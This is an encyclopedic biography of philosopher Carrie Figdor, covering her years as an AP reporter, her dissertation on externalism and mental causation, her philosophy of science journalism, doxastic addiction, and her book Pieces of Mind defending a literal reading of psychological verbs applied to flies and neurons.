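# Carrie Figdor: From News Reporter to Philosopher of Mind

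## From The Associated Press to the University of Iowa

Carrie Figdor is a professor of philosophy at the University of Iowa. She spent eleven years as a journalist with The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, before completing a doctorate in philosophy at the City University of New York (CUNY) in 2005. Most of her published work is about two connected questions: which things have minds, and how scientists and philosophers should define mental abilities such as remembering or deciding. She also writes about journalism ethics and how the public learns about science.

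Philosophy of mind studies what minds are, how they relate to brains and bodies, and which beings have them. Some of its problems are very old, and others come from recent biology. *What Is Biological Modality*, the abstract of a talk (Figdor, 2026), opens with one of the newer problems: "Could a brainless biological entity be conscious?" The question applies to much of the living world, since plants and bacteria have no brains.

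Figdor often approaches such questions through language. A psychological predicate is the part of a sentence that attributes a mental state or activity to a subject, such as "decides", "prefers" or "remembers". Readers find nothing odd in "the voter decides", but biologists also report that neurons prefer and that plants and fruit flies decide. Figdor gives these examples in an abstract on the *Carrie Figdor* page of PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. One can take these reports as fact, as metaphor, or as shorthand for something more ordinary.

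Which reading seems natural depends partly on anthropocentrism about the mind, the habit of treating the human version of a mental ability as the standard for having it. Scrub jays, for example, hide food and later go back for it. If remembering a past event means reliving it the way people do, then a jay remembers hiding its food only to the extent that its inner life resembles ours. Someone who gives up that standard needs another, and Figdor has spent much of her later career looking for one.

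### Reporting and graduate school

Figdor earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Swarthmore College in 1981. According to her University of Iowa faculty page, *Carrie Figdor*, she worked for The Associated Press (AP) in Caracas, Seattle and New York from 1986 to 1997. She reportedly also worked as a local correspondent for The Wall Street Journal in Caracas from 1986 to 1988. This is consistent with a 2013 profile, *Carrie Figdor*, by the American Philosophical Association (APA) Committee on the Status of Women, which describes her as a former newswoman for the AP "and other news organizations". Her AP stories reportedly dealt mostly with government, international relations and society. This account of her journalism career is based on university pages and a curriculum vitae, not on a collection of her signed articles.

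Figdor moved into philosophy gradually. She received a master's degree from the CUNY Graduate Center in 1997, the year her AP job ended, so she presumably did some of the coursework while reporting in New York. Her doctorate took another eight years, and for the last five she taught at Rutgers University-Newark as an adjunct lecturer. Her first listed article, on whether mental representations can trigger behavior, appeared in 2003, two years before she finished the doctorate.

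Michael Devitt, a philosopher best known for work on language, supervised Figdor's dissertation, *Externalism and the causal efficacy of content* (2005). It addresses an apparent conflict between two claims about the content of mental states, or what a person's beliefs and desires are about. The first claim is that content has causal effects. Figdor's example is Socrates, who stayed in an Athenian jail because he believed that disobeying the city's laws was unjust and he wanted to act justly. He might have left if he had believed something different.

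The second claim is externalism, the view that a thinker's surroundings partly fix the content of the thinker's thoughts. The PhilPapers section *externalism and mental causation*, which Figdor edits, illustrates it with an example that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the example, you have an exact physical double on a planet where some other substance looks and behaves like water. Your thoughts are about water and your double's are about the other substance, even though nothing inside your heads differs.

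If you and your double each reach for a glass, the same nerves fire and the same muscles contract. If the two thoughts differ in content while everything in the two bodies matches, content appears to contribute nothing to the movement. That would cast doubt on the explanation of Socrates' conduct and every ordinary explanation like it.

Figdor replied that nothing rules out in advance a causal role for contents that depend on the environment, and worked through the opposing arguments. She treated one by Jerry Fodor, a leading philosopher of cognitive science, as the hardest. Fodor held that mental causation is intelligible only if mental properties are identical to neural properties or supervene on them. Mental properties supervene on neural ones if two people cannot differ mentally without also differing neurally. But you and your double seem to differ mentally while being neurally identical.

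According to Figdor, Fodor's argument works only if neural properties are intrinsic, meaning that a piece of brain has them regardless of its surroundings. Many familiar properties are extrinsic. For example, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, without changing herself. Figdor argued that evidence from quantum chemistry and neuroscience does not justify assuming that all neural properties are intrinsic. Some of the neural properties that have causal roles in computational theories of mind may well be extrinsic. In that case, environment-dependent contents could supervene on environment-dependent neural properties, and Fodor's own principle would hold.

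The solution is conditional, as the "may" indicates. A critic could grant that what a neuron does depends on the cells around it and still ask how any of its properties depend on what fills a planet's lakes. But as is typical of her later work, Figdor finds an assumption about the brain in a philosophical argument and asks whether the relevant science supports it. She continued to work on the subject after her doctorate, publishing on intrinsic and extrinsic properties in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2008 and on externalism in *Minds & Machines* in 2009.

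### The Iowa appointments

After her doctorate, Figdor spent two years as a visiting assistant professor at Claremont McKenna College in California. The University of Iowa hired her as an assistant professor in 2007. She taught at Duke University in spring 2012, and Iowa promoted her to associate professor with tenure in 2013.

Figdor's home department at Iowa is philosophy, where she also directs undergraduate studies. She has two other faculty appointments, one in Psychological and Brain Sciences, Iowa's psychology department, and one in the Interdisciplinary Graduate Program in Neuroscience. Faculty in this doctoral program come from many departments, so students can train across biology, medicine and psychology. The university's career list names the Iowa Neuroscience Institute, a research body, instead of the graduate program. It also dates all three affiliations from 2013, though the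 APA committee's profile from September of that year mentions only philosophy and neuroscience.

The date of Figdor's promotion to full professor is less clear. Her faculty page gives her title as Professor, but its career list ends with associate professor, "2013-Current". Iowa Now (2019), the university's news service, called her an associate professor in February 2019, and so did her hosts in Edinburgh for a fellowship that began in March 2020. By March 2023 the news service was calling her "Professor Carrie Figdor" in *CLAS philosophy professor receives $234,000 research grant* (2023). Journalists use "professor" loosely for any rank, so this is weak evidence, but it points to a promotion between 2020 and early 2023. A University of Iowa listing connected with its search for a vice president for research gives her present title as professor in philosophy and professor in Psychological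 and Brain Sciences.

### Pittsburgh, Edinburgh and Austria

Figdor spent 2013–14 as a research fellow in Pittsburgh, working on her first book. The University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, on its page *Carrie Figdor*, listed the project as *Pieces of Mind: A Humanistic Defense of Mechanistic Explanation of Mind*. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by identifying its parts and showing how they work together, such as explaining a heartbeat by how valves and muscle work. Figdor wanted to know how researchers form concepts of mental activities so that explanations of the mind can connect with explanations in biology. The plan relied on the difference between processes and objects. Remembering happens over time, so concepts made for objects such as stones or organs may fit it badly.

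The book came out in 2018 with the same main title but a new subtitle, *The Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates*. The new subtitle shifted the focus from how to explain mental activities to what has them. It was also nearly the same as the title of a paper Figdor reported finishing at Pittsburgh.

Her connection with the University of Edinburgh began in the summer of 2015, when she visited its Eidyn Research Centre. Around the same time, Iowa gave her an internal grant to study how cognitively impaired people dehumanize others in a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the 1960s originals, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks.

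In February 2019, the American Philosophical Association announced that Figdor had been awarded the APA Edinburgh Fellowship (*Iowa's Carrie Figdor Is Awarded the APA Edinburgh Fellowship*, 2019). She held it at the Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities from March to August 2020, with an honorary extension to January 2021, according to the institute's page *Dr Carrie Figdor*.

The Edinburgh project concerned mindreading, the everyday practice of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to other people. On the usual account, people do this to explain and predict what others do. One of Figdor's examples is a man who pulled a trigger because he believed that another man meant to harm him. She proposed a general theory of mindreading in terms of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or excusing. The example suggests why this might help, since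 a sentence about the man's belief can be an explanation in one setting and a plea of self-defense in another.

Figdor also tied the project to moral questions. People often justify treating animals in ways they may not treat humans by citing mental capacities that the animals lack. As people learned more about what chimpanzees can do, attitudes and laws on experimenting with them changed. So a theory of how people attribute minds also partly explains how they decide whom they may harm.

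Figdor's most recent fellowship was in Austria, at the Konrad Lorenz Institute (KLI), which supports research on evolution and cognition. She was a visiting fellow there from January 15 to April 15, 2026 (KLI, 2026). Her project, "Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem", dealt with claims about what kinds of minds are possible, including the question about brainless organisms quoted above. She gave the talk that opened with that question at the institute on March 12. By then she was also an honorary professor in Edinburgh's School of Philosophy, Psychology and Language Sciences, a post that KLI's *Carrie Figdor* biography lists alongside her Iowa ones.

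### Two collaborative studies

Most of Figdor's papers are arguments she wrote alone, but for two others she and her colleagues gathered data.

In 2012, Figdor, Molly Paxton and Valerie Tiberius published "Quantifying the Gender Gap" in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*. Philosophers already knew that women were a minority in their departments. Figdor and her coauthors compared the proportion of women at successive stages, from introductory courses upward, to find where women leave the field. The largest drop came between students taking an introductory philosophy course and students majoring in the subject. This matters for the choice of remedy, because fairer hiring or better treatment of doctoral students cannot bring back women who left as undergraduates.

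They also found that the early drop was smaller at schools where women made up a larger share of the philosophy faculty. The comparison cannot establish that women who teach philosophy encourage other women to study it, because a department that hires more women may also differ in other ways, such as what it teaches or how people behave in its seminars. Figdor returned to the subject in a 2016 chapter with Matthew Drabek. She also served on the APA's Committee on the Status of Women and was diversity chair of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology.

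The other study belongs to experimental philosophy, in which researchers test claims about what "we" ordinarily think by asking people. Philosophers have traditionally held that free will is necessary for moral responsibility, so nobody can rightly blame a person who did not act freely. In a 2015 paper in *Mind & Language*, summarized on PhilPeople, Figdor and Mark Phelan reported experiments on whether people without philosophical training agree.

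Anyone who believes that free will is necessary for responsibility should never judge that an agent was responsible but not free. Figdor and Phelan found that ordinary people do not treat free will as necessary for responsibility. They also suggested that, in some circumstances, responsibility may be necessary for free will.

Figdor and Phelan also argued that earlier experiments had approached the subject badly by mostly asking whether people are compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if prior causes determine everything we do, or incompatibilists, who think that it cannot. They proposed letting judgments of freedom and judgments of responsibility vary separately, each in response to many factors, and examining how both change.

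A defender of the traditional view can fairly answer that people are often wrong or inconsistent about their own concepts, and that a survey cannot show what responsibility requires. The results are a bigger problem for philosophers who base the principle on common sense, because those philosophers now need other support for it.

### The podcast

Figdor has co-hosted the podcast *New Books in Philosophy* since 2011. In each episode, a host interviews a philosopher about a recently published book. The series belongs to the New Books Network, a group of podcasts that do the same for other academic fields. Hosting is somewhat like her first job, since she has to learn a stranger's specialty and then ask about it in terms outsiders can follow.

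Figdor interviews guests about subjects well beyond her own research. The episodes listed on New Books Network's *Carrie Figdor* page cover grief, the nature of species, the limits of language, misinformation and whether the universe has a purpose, and two are about artificial intelligence. She interviewed Eric Schwitzgebel about *The Weirdness of the World* (2024). He had been one of three commentators on *Pieces of Mind* in a 2020 journal symposium, where Figdor replied to their criticisms.

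## Philosophical work on news and science reporting

Figdor has published on journalism since 2010, mostly about when people are justified in believing the news. The author's note to her *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) describes this work as "philosophy of science journalism", a combination of her two professions. Her early papers defend objective reporting. Her later ones examine whom audiences trust, why they trust them, and what happens when they cannot stop trusting them.

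### Whether news can be objective

Many media critics think bias in the news is inevitable and want journalists to give up on objectivity. The Prindle Institute (2021), an ethics center, set out a common version of their argument, which holds that reporters cannot help using their own beliefs and interests when they choose stories and facts. On this view, since nobody can be perfectly objective, a reporter who adopts an objective stance deceives readers into granting the reporter an authority that no journalist has.

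Figdor had answered arguments of this kind in two papers from 2010. In *Objectivity in the News*, she argued that the main arguments for inevitable bias fail and identified what makes objective news hard to produce. The other paper, a chapter, opens with its conclusion, as a news story would: "Never bury the lead; of course, objective news is possible."

In *Is Objective News Possible?*, Figdor defines objective news as news that can give people knowledge or justified belief about the world. Every statement in an objective report needs enough objective evidence, meaning evidence that anyone should accept. A reporter who sees ten bodies in the road after a bomb explodes has such evidence that at least ten people died. An objective report may still contain false statements, because good evidence can mislead. But it should not include guesses that happen to be true, or value judgments as long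 as people disagree about whether anyone can verify them.

On this definition, objectivity is a property of reports rather than reporters. Figdor notes that Einstein had a subjective point of view like everyone else, but that this does not make E = mc² subjective. The definition also weakens the charge of deception, because a newspaper that calls a report objective is making a claim about the evidence for the report and need not pretend that its staff have no opinions.

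A more sophisticated argument for skepticism, from the philosophy of science, is that values shape perception itself, so two people with the same senses and concepts but different values see different things. In Figdor's example, reporters for the Jerusalem Post and Al-Jazeera watch the same person enter Gaza. The Jerusalem Post reporter cannot see an armed oppressor and the Al-Jazeera reporter cannot see an Israeli soldier, although both understand both descriptions. If values affect perception this way, no observation could objectively verify anything.

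Figdor doubts that perception works this way, but argues that the conclusion would not follow even if it did. It would follow only that two people must share values to see the same thing, and people can share values. The skeptic also has to assume that nobody can objectively verify values, a disputed claim that the argument does not support. The argument is therefore incomplete, but its conclusion could still be true, and a skeptic with independent reasons for both assumptions could rebuild it.

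Another argument concerns how editors decide which events are news, which facts to include and what goes first. Critics say that these choices inevitably reflect the editor's values, and that the published report therefore does too. Figdor replies that editors can base their choices on reasons that any skilled editor would accept, such as what the audience already knows, how much space there is and how good the evidence is by deadline. She proposes a test modeled on replication in science, in which other skilled editors are put in the same circumstances to see whether they make the same choices. She concedes that editors must at least value their audience's interests, but thinks this may be a value that anyone who wants to inform people ought to hold.

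One of Figdor's own examples shows a weakness in the test. Mainstream reporters missed the story of segregation and terror against African Americans in the South, and an outsider, Ida B. Wells, broke it. Figdor uses the case to show that bias in the news as a whole does not taint every story. But the editors who missed the story would probably have passed her test, because they shared a blind spot and so would have agreed with one another. Agreement among editors is good evidence of objectivity only if they don't share the same blind spots.

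The defense therefore refutes the claim that objective news is impossible, which is all Figdor set out to do. She is much more critical of actual news. Accurate reporting is expensive, audiences want color, and reporters want recognition, which objective reporting rarely brings. A wire-service reporter, as Figdor once was, may do extensive work on a story that credits only the service. She also blames journalists' training. Science students spend years learning to design experiments and test rival hypotheses, while journalists have inherited a "hodgepodge of traditional practices", including getting one quotation from each side.

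Christopher Meyers, who edited the book containing the chapter, later argued for openly partisan reporting. He thinks neutrality is neither achievable nor desirable, and that readers should consult outlets with different politics. In the review *Media Ethics, Free Speech, and the Requirements of Democracy*, Lee (2019) asked how those readers should decide between conflicting accounts. Under Figdor's standard, they can at least look for the evidence behind each statement. Jagannathan and Ence Morse (2026) wrote in *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity* that it is still far from clear what journalistic objectivity is.

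### Responsibility for science news

In *(When) Is Science Reporting Ethical?*, Figdor (2017) asked what a reporter should do when the research being covered is unreliable. By some estimates, as many as half of the articles in peer-reviewed journals across a range of fields report results that are probably false. While a reporter at a bombing can count the dead, one covering a psychology experiment usually has to take the researchers' word for the result.

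Fraud is only a small part of the problem. More often, researchers analyze their data in several ways until something looks significant, or stop collecting data once they have the result they want. Studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished. In a sample of 1,000 psychology papers that Figdor cites, about three times as many results just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance as just missed it, a difference that chance alone would not produce.

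Many journalists lack the expertise to notice. They can't judge what to believe, so they judge whom to believe, which Figdor calls the lay stance. One British science news editor said in an interview that he or she had "absolutely no qualms" about quoting a paper's author in full and without questions if the paper had passed peer review at Nature. The editor admitted that this sounded awful, but explained that news is a fast business.

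If such a paper is wrong and the newspaper repeats the error, Figdor argues that journalists share the blame, even though the scientists have the expertise. A reporter who adds no errors still passes on bad findings along with good ones, and quoting another scientist does not make a result more reliable. If nobody sorts the findings, the responsible policy would be to stop covering the field until its researchers improve their methods. She concludes that scientists and journalists produce science news together and are both responsible for whether it is reliable.

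Journalists can also misrepresent good science. Reporters who cannot assess the evidence often quote both sides, which makes uncertainty about the facts look like a difference of opinion. Climate change coverage that gave both sides, for example, confused the public about a nearly unanimous scientific consensus.

Figdor's remedies include conferences at which scientists and journalists review the research and coverage on a topic, public grants that require teams to include independent journalists, and much better training in statistics. At one climate workshop for environmental journalists, participants especially liked reading scientific papers together, but they read the introductions and discussions, whereas scientists often read only the methods and results because those sections contain the data.

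Training would help with some of these failures more than others. A numerate reporter can be suspicious of a result that barely reaches significance, but cannot see studies that were never submitted for publication. Journalists who join research teams may go easier on their colleagues than they would on sources. Figdor acknowledges that journalists fear losing control of the news in this way, but mainly treats this fear as something they need to overcome.

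### Readers who distrust the source

Even a well-verified story can't inform readers who reject it. In *Trust Me*, Figdor (2019) considered what a climate of distrust in the United States means for balance, the practice of presenting both sides fairly. Her abstract on PhilPeople describes a two-step model of how trust affects whether people accept what others tell them.

According to Lee, Figdor rejects the assumption behind the usual case for balance, that readers want true beliefs and judge for themselves what the evidence supports. Figdor instead holds that readers engage in motivated reasoning, in which their goals and loyalties influence what they conclude. On this view, readers weigh what Figdor calls information risk, which includes any threat to their self-image or relationships and any conflict with what they already believe and value.

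Imagine a rancher who reads in a national newspaper that cattle are a major source of greenhouse gases. Her neighbors consider the paper hostile to people like them. If she believed the article, she might have to think worse of her work and argue with her friends. That risk makes her less willing to trust the paper, so she does not accept what it reports. Quoting an industry spokesman late in the article would not change much. She might be more receptive if the article gave the same facts but began with how ranchers can protect their land from drought.

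Figdor still thinks balance can help. People differ in how much of this risk they can tolerate, and some still care enough about the truth to take it. But balance now has a more limited role, and it helps only if reporters have checked the facts first. Otherwise it does the damage she described in climate coverage.

Lee objects that journalists are also prone to motivated reasoning, which may keep them from balanced reporting. Figdor's earlier work suggests part of an answer, since a biased person can write a well-supported report. But someone still has to check that support, and a reporter who wants a story to be true may stop checking too soon. Having editors with different loyalties would help more than telling each reporter to be neutral.

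### Stephen John on honesty, and Figdor's reply

If people often distrust accurate information, scientists should perhaps put effective communication ahead of candor. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that sincerity, transparency and honesty are not always virtues when scientific institutions address the public. His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

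As Figdor explains it, John thinks people learn from such institutions in two steps. First, they believe the institution is working properly, so the best explanation of its claim is that the claim meets scientific standards. Second, they accept that they too should believe whatever meets those standards. Many climate change deniers reject the first step because they think politics or money explains the institution's claims. With astrology, most people reject the second step. They may grant that an astrologer has followed the rules of astrology but not see those rules as a reason to believe a horoscope.

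On this model, sincerity is not required. The private beliefs of the institution's members do not matter much, so a spokesperson who doubts the consensus may properly state it anyway. Transparency can backfire because many people have a naive idea of how science works. They may think, for example, that scientists should never be stubborn, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters before there is enough evidence for it. When they see how scientists behave, they may lose trust in sound results. Honesty about uncertainty can keep policymakers from acting. John's analogy is a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because only that will bring the villagers. The shout is false, but it leads them to the true belief that the sheep are in danger.

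Figdor replies that the model leaves out a step. People hear from many sources at once, including universities, companies, cable channels and whatever their friends share online. To learn from the IPCC, they must also give scientific institutions and standards priority over the others. John takes that priority for granted, but Figdor thinks science no longer has it automatically and must earn it back. Being open is one way to do that, because it treats people with respect. Psychologists responded to failed replications in their field partly by being more open about their methods, and The New York Times now explains to readers how it verifies its reports.

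Figdor defends honesty by appealing to one of John's own principles. John condemns "wishful speaking", in which scientists assert poorly established claims for some practical end, because it treats people's beliefs as mere means. Figdor argues that the shepherd does the same thing when he manipulates the villagers' beliefs to get them up the hill, and that this is disrespectful even though they also learn something true. This is her best argument, since John cannot easily reject a principle he relies on. He could reply that the shepherd serves the villagers' own interest in knowing about the danger, but he would then have to explain why that excuses deceiving them about its size.

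The reply on sincerity is less convincing. Figdor discusses a creationist who teaches evolution, and argues that the teacher is insincere in taking the job, not in what they say in class. She compares the teacher to a journalist who repeats propaganda under an authoritarian government, since both may lose their jobs if they say what they think. But a dissenting IPCC scientist may face no such pressure. Journalists have a simpler solution, which is to attribute claims to their sources, as Figdor mentions in a footnote. A scientist who says "the panel concluded that" can likewise be sincere while doubting the conclusion.

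Her claims for transparency are also partly empirical. The Times example shows that a major newspaper thinks openness is worth the effort, but it doesn't show that openness makes readers trust the paper more. Figdor concedes that transparency may not lead to acceptance. She limits her conclusion mainly to science journalism, so John could accept much of it and still defend an exception for scientific institutions.

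### News addiction and free speech

In *Doxastic Addiction and Effective Interventions* (2025), Figdor argued that some people who keep trusting a source whatever they learn about it are literally addicts. "Doxastic" means related to belief. A doxastic addict has lost control over what she believes because she cannot stop trusting a particular source, even when she has good evidence that it is unreliable.

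Figdor first argues that addiction does not require a drug, since gambling can be addictive, and that all addictions involve a loss of control. She draws on the philosopher Neil Levy, who explains drug addiction as a disorder in which people alternate between believing they are better off using and believing they are not. Figdor adds that a belief that never changes can be just as out of control. She notes that in practice people also diagnose addiction by its harms, such as lost jobs and broken families.

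Her main example is Alex Jones, the host of Infowars, who told his audience that actors had staged the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Many listeners who believed him changed their minds when they saw death certificates and other evidence, but a few never did. On Figdor's account, those who changed their minds may have been gullible or stubborn, while some of those who never did may be addicts.

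The distinction affects how to help. Nguyen (2020), in *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, described echo chambers as groups whose members have learned to distrust all outside sources, and suggested that escaping may require a radical "rebooting" of one's beliefs. Figdor compares this to telling an addict to go cold turkey, which may work for some people, but those with the least control are likely to relapse. She recommends changing the social setting instead, for example by making the trusted source harder to reach. She also speculates that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and trust, might help as a treatment.

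The most contested part of the chapter concerns the law. Figdor defines "doxastic pushing" as speech that aims to destroy other people's control over whom they trust. She argues that free speech is supposed to protect people who can think for themselves, so it does not include a right to take that ability away. She proposes regulating such speech in degrees, as governments do with drugs, and creating a new civil offense. She opposes a total ban on manipulating trust because most people who encounter such manipulation do not become addicted.

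Figdor acknowledges that it is hard to tell when a speaker has crossed the line, since both the act and the harm have to be inferred from behavior. She says that Jones, her own example, probably does not care which conspiracy theory he promotes as long as it makes money. If money is his aim, a court would have to show that he also intended to destroy his listeners' control, or Figdor would have to drop intention from the definition.

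A deeper problem is that her diagnosis depends partly on social approval. Figdor says that a devout believer and a doxastic addict may be equally unable to change their minds, and that the difference is whether society tolerates the resulting behavior. That may be a reasonable test for deciding whom to offer treatment, but it is a dangerous one for restricting speech. In a society where most people are wrong about something important, officials could mistake a dissenter's firmness for addiction and punish whoever persuaded her. Figdor would require that the dissenter also be unresponsive to evidence, but the same officials would decide what the evidence showed.

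Some apparent addicts may also be reasoning normally. Levy, in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, argued that adjusting one's beliefs to those of others in an echo chamber is rational. Figdor can accept this for most members, since she thinks only some are addicts, but she then needs a way to tell which ones are. She suggests using incentives, since closed-minded people would change their ways if they had a strong enough reason to, while doxastic addicts would not. But she also reports that many drug addicts quit when they face losing their jobs, so the same test would fail to identify many of them as addicts.

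## Do neurons decide? The papers on mind and brain and Pieces of Mind

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor argued that when biologists write that neurons prefer or fruit flies decide, the verbs refer to the same activities as in sentences about people. The book grew out of earlier papers in which she questioned how closely mental functions depend on particular brain structures, and whether mental verbs apply only to people. It received an honorable mention for the American Philosophical Association's 2019 Sanders Book Prize.

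### Mental functions and brain structures

Figdor's "Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions" (2010) is about multiple realization, the idea that different physical structures can carry out the same mental function. Hilary Putnam popularized the idea with examples such as pain in an octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours. If an octopus and a person can both be in pain, pain is not identical to any one kind of human brain state.

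Other philosophers used neuroscience to argue against this. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that researchers learn about human brain areas by studying monkeys, and that they identify those areas partly by their functions. They argued that this method works because the same functions go with the same structures across species. If each species performed the same mental functions with different structures, researchers would learn little about humans from studying monkeys.

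Figdor replied that neuroscientists had themselves proposed an alternative to matching each function with one structure. They call it degeneracy: structurally different parts can do the same job. Suppose either of two brain circuits is enough for reading a word aloud. A patient who loses one circuit to a stroke can still read, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that the lost circuit had nothing to do with reading. Researchers who expect degeneracy look for patients with damage to both circuits and compare what they find with brain scans of healthy readers.

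Degeneracy gives multiple realization a biological meaning that researchers can test. But it supports less than Putnam wanted, because both circuits are made of human neurons and a skeptic can call them two versions of one structure. Degeneracy undermines the argument from brain maps but doesn't show that an octopus has our kind of pain.

Even if a mental function can survive a change of structure, the question remains what a mental function is. In *Verbs and Minds* (2014), Figdor answered that it is an activity, a view she calls verbialism. On this view, explaining remembering, like explaining digesting, means explaining how it happens.

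### Why verbs extend more easily than nouns

In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (*Synthese*, 2014), Figdor turned from activities to the words for them. Her opponents think psychological predicates apply literally only to humans, or to animals much like them. She asked what English would look like if they were right.

Some verbs are restricted in this way. Only dancers literally pirouette, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor. But both dancers and the earth literally rotate. If psychological verbs were like "pirouette", most would be rare and specific, and would sound figurative when applied to anything else.

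Figdor found a different pattern in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Its noun hierarchies can have fifteen or more levels, but its verb hierarchies rarely have more than four. "Prefer" has two common senses, liking something better and choosing between alternatives, and neither is explicitly limited to people. Its two rare senses are explicitly limited to people, since one involves social favor and the other paying one creditor before another.

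She also used experiments on how people name what they see. People usually call a dog a dog, not a mammal, but they often choose a more general word for an action. In one study, 59 of 64 people called a pictured action "eating", although English has narrower verbs such as "munching". Translation suggests that verbs carry less information than nouns. An English speaker says that a bottle floated into a cave, while a Spanish speaker says that it entered the cave floating. The nouns pick out the same bottle in both languages, but each verb describes only part of what happened, and other words supply the rest. Because verbs specify so little about their subjects, they can easily be used with new ones.

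An opponent might answer that "prefer" has become ambiguous, like "cookie", which can mean a biscuit or a piece of computer code. Linguists test for this by joining the two uses in one sentence. "The child and the computer each had a cookie stored" sounds like a pun. Figdor hears no pun when someone says that infants and neurons both prefer certain patterns, though other listeners may.

In *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel said he was not qualified to judge the linguistics, but doubted that people resisted Figdor's view because of it. He thought the suggestion that neurons have minds put them off. He reported that Figdor agreed and was already putting less weight on the technical arguments.

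The linguistic evidence shows that nothing about verbs in general prevents "prefer" from applying to a neuron. Figdor says in answer to a reviewer that "the linguistics is for my opponents" and that whether neurons do prefer anything is a question for neuroscience.

### What Literalism claims

Literalism is Figdor's view that psychological predicates in factual scientific reports about nonhumans are best read literally, with the same reference as for humans. It applies to peer-reviewed research, not to popular writing such as Richard Dawkins's talk of selfish genes. On this view, "decides" refers to the same capacity in a fly as in a person, however much their ways of deciding differ.

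Literalism could be true even if flies don't decide. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, part of a Brains blog series about the book, Figdor considers the possibility that all this research is bad and that only humans have psychological properties. The sentences about flies would then be false but still literal. Literalism also doesn't imply that neurons have feelings, or that every living thing has every mental ability.

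Figdor compares the change she sees in psychology to the history of the word "gold". People once identified gold by its look and feel. Chemists later found its atomic structure, and people began using that structure to decide what counted as gold, even when appearances were misleading. She thinks scientists are now doing the same with mental abilities, so that the human case becomes one example instead of the standard. People already accept this for vision. A mantis shrimp's eyes are very different from ours, but nobody says it sees only metaphorically.

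Chemists had atomic structure to replace the look of gold. Figdor's main candidate for psychology is the mathematical model.

### The argument from shared models

In *2. The Evidence*, another post in the series, Figdor explains that a model consists of a mathematical structure and a construal, which specifies what the symbols stand for. The Lotka-Volterra equations, for example, describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together. Researchers first applied them to sharks and cod, and later to foxes and rabbits. They can try a model on anything, but the data determine whether it fits.

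Her main psychological example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff developed to explain quick choices between two options. In the model, a person collects noisy evidence that pushes a running total toward one of two thresholds, and chooses when it reaches either one. Weak evidence makes the total drift slowly. Higher thresholds make choices slower but more accurate. For example, if the drift and the noise both equal 1, doubling each threshold's distance from the starting point from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88 to 98 percent but makes the average decision take about two and a half times as long.

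DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies in 2014. They trained flies to distinguish a stronger concentration of an odor from a weaker one, then made the concentrations more alike. The flies did worse on the harder comparisons, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in FoxP took longer to reach similar accuracy; related human genes affect speech and movement.

Figdor builds an argument on this case by adapting a traditional reply to doubts about other people's minds. My choices come from my decision-making, and a model of that process also fits the choices of others, including fruit flies. Either the model's terms mean the same thing for them as for me, or I am a special case. The first hypothesis is simpler, so they probably make decisions too.

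The book's other main example is the temporal-difference model of learning, which researchers have extended from people and animals to neurons. Its central idea is that a learner adjusts an expectation by a fraction of its error. When no later reward is involved, the rule is:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (actual reward − expected reward)

With an expected reward of 0.4, an actual reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error is 0.6 and the new expectation is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the same reward comes again, the error is only 0.54, and the expectation rises to 0.514.

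If the same equation fits both a person's guesses in a gambling game and a neuron's activity, then something in each changes in the same way in response to rewards. But the fit alone does not show that the neuron has expectations, let alone that it hopes for anything. Nobody thinks a thermometer learns, yet one that closes a tenth of the gap to room temperature every few seconds follows the same arithmetic.

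So the argument also depends on the construal, and Figdor partly accepts this. As García Rodríguez quotes her, the psychological terms belong in the neuron model because researchers built it to explain "phenomena to which these concepts already applied". She also says that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water made decisions, but scientists would have good reasons to reject that conclusion. A shared equation therefore supports a shared capacity only when other evidence supports it too.

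### Nonsense, metaphor or technical sense

Anyone who rejects Literalism needs another account of what the scientists mean. Figdor considers three.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it is nonsense to say that a brain or a neuron decides. They argue that only a whole person or animal can decide, and that saying a part does so commits the "mereological fallacy". Figdor answers that no such rule holds for activities in general. A planet's parts are not planets, but when the planet rotates, they rotate too. She adds that evidence such as successful models can change the proper use of a word.

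One of Hacker's defenders asked on the blog whether a leg can run. Figdor allowed that running may by definition need a creature with legs. The dispute is then whether deciding is more like running or rotating, and Bennett and Hacker cannot settle it just by citing the human case.

A related worry is that if neurons decide, explaining a person's decisions by those of neurons assumes what it should explain. Philosophers usually answer that the parts must have simpler abilities than the whole, down to parts with no mental abilities at all. Figdor thinks this is unnecessary, since one law can explain rotation in both planets and atoms. Smortchkova, in a review also titled *Pieces of Mind*, replies that color is different, because physicists explain it by how surfaces reflect light, not by smaller colored parts. Figdor's example does not rule out that deciding is like color.

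The second alternative is to read such statements as metaphors, a view Figdor attributes to Wilfrid Sellars and John Searle. She replies that the usual tests for metaphor give no clear result here unless one already assumes that "prefer" has a specifically human meaning. In her response to Schwitzgebel's post, she asked who had ever thought that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were speaking figuratively when they reported in 1962 that a cell preferred a slit of a certain width and angle.

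Figdor takes most seriously the third alternative, that scientists use the words literally but in a technical sense that differs from the human one. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she describes two versions of this view: when the subject is a fly, "decides" refers either to behavior alone or to a weaker ability related to the human one. She asks what justifies the difference in meaning when the same model fits both flies and humans, and argues that people who call the fly's ability weaker have already made humans the standard.

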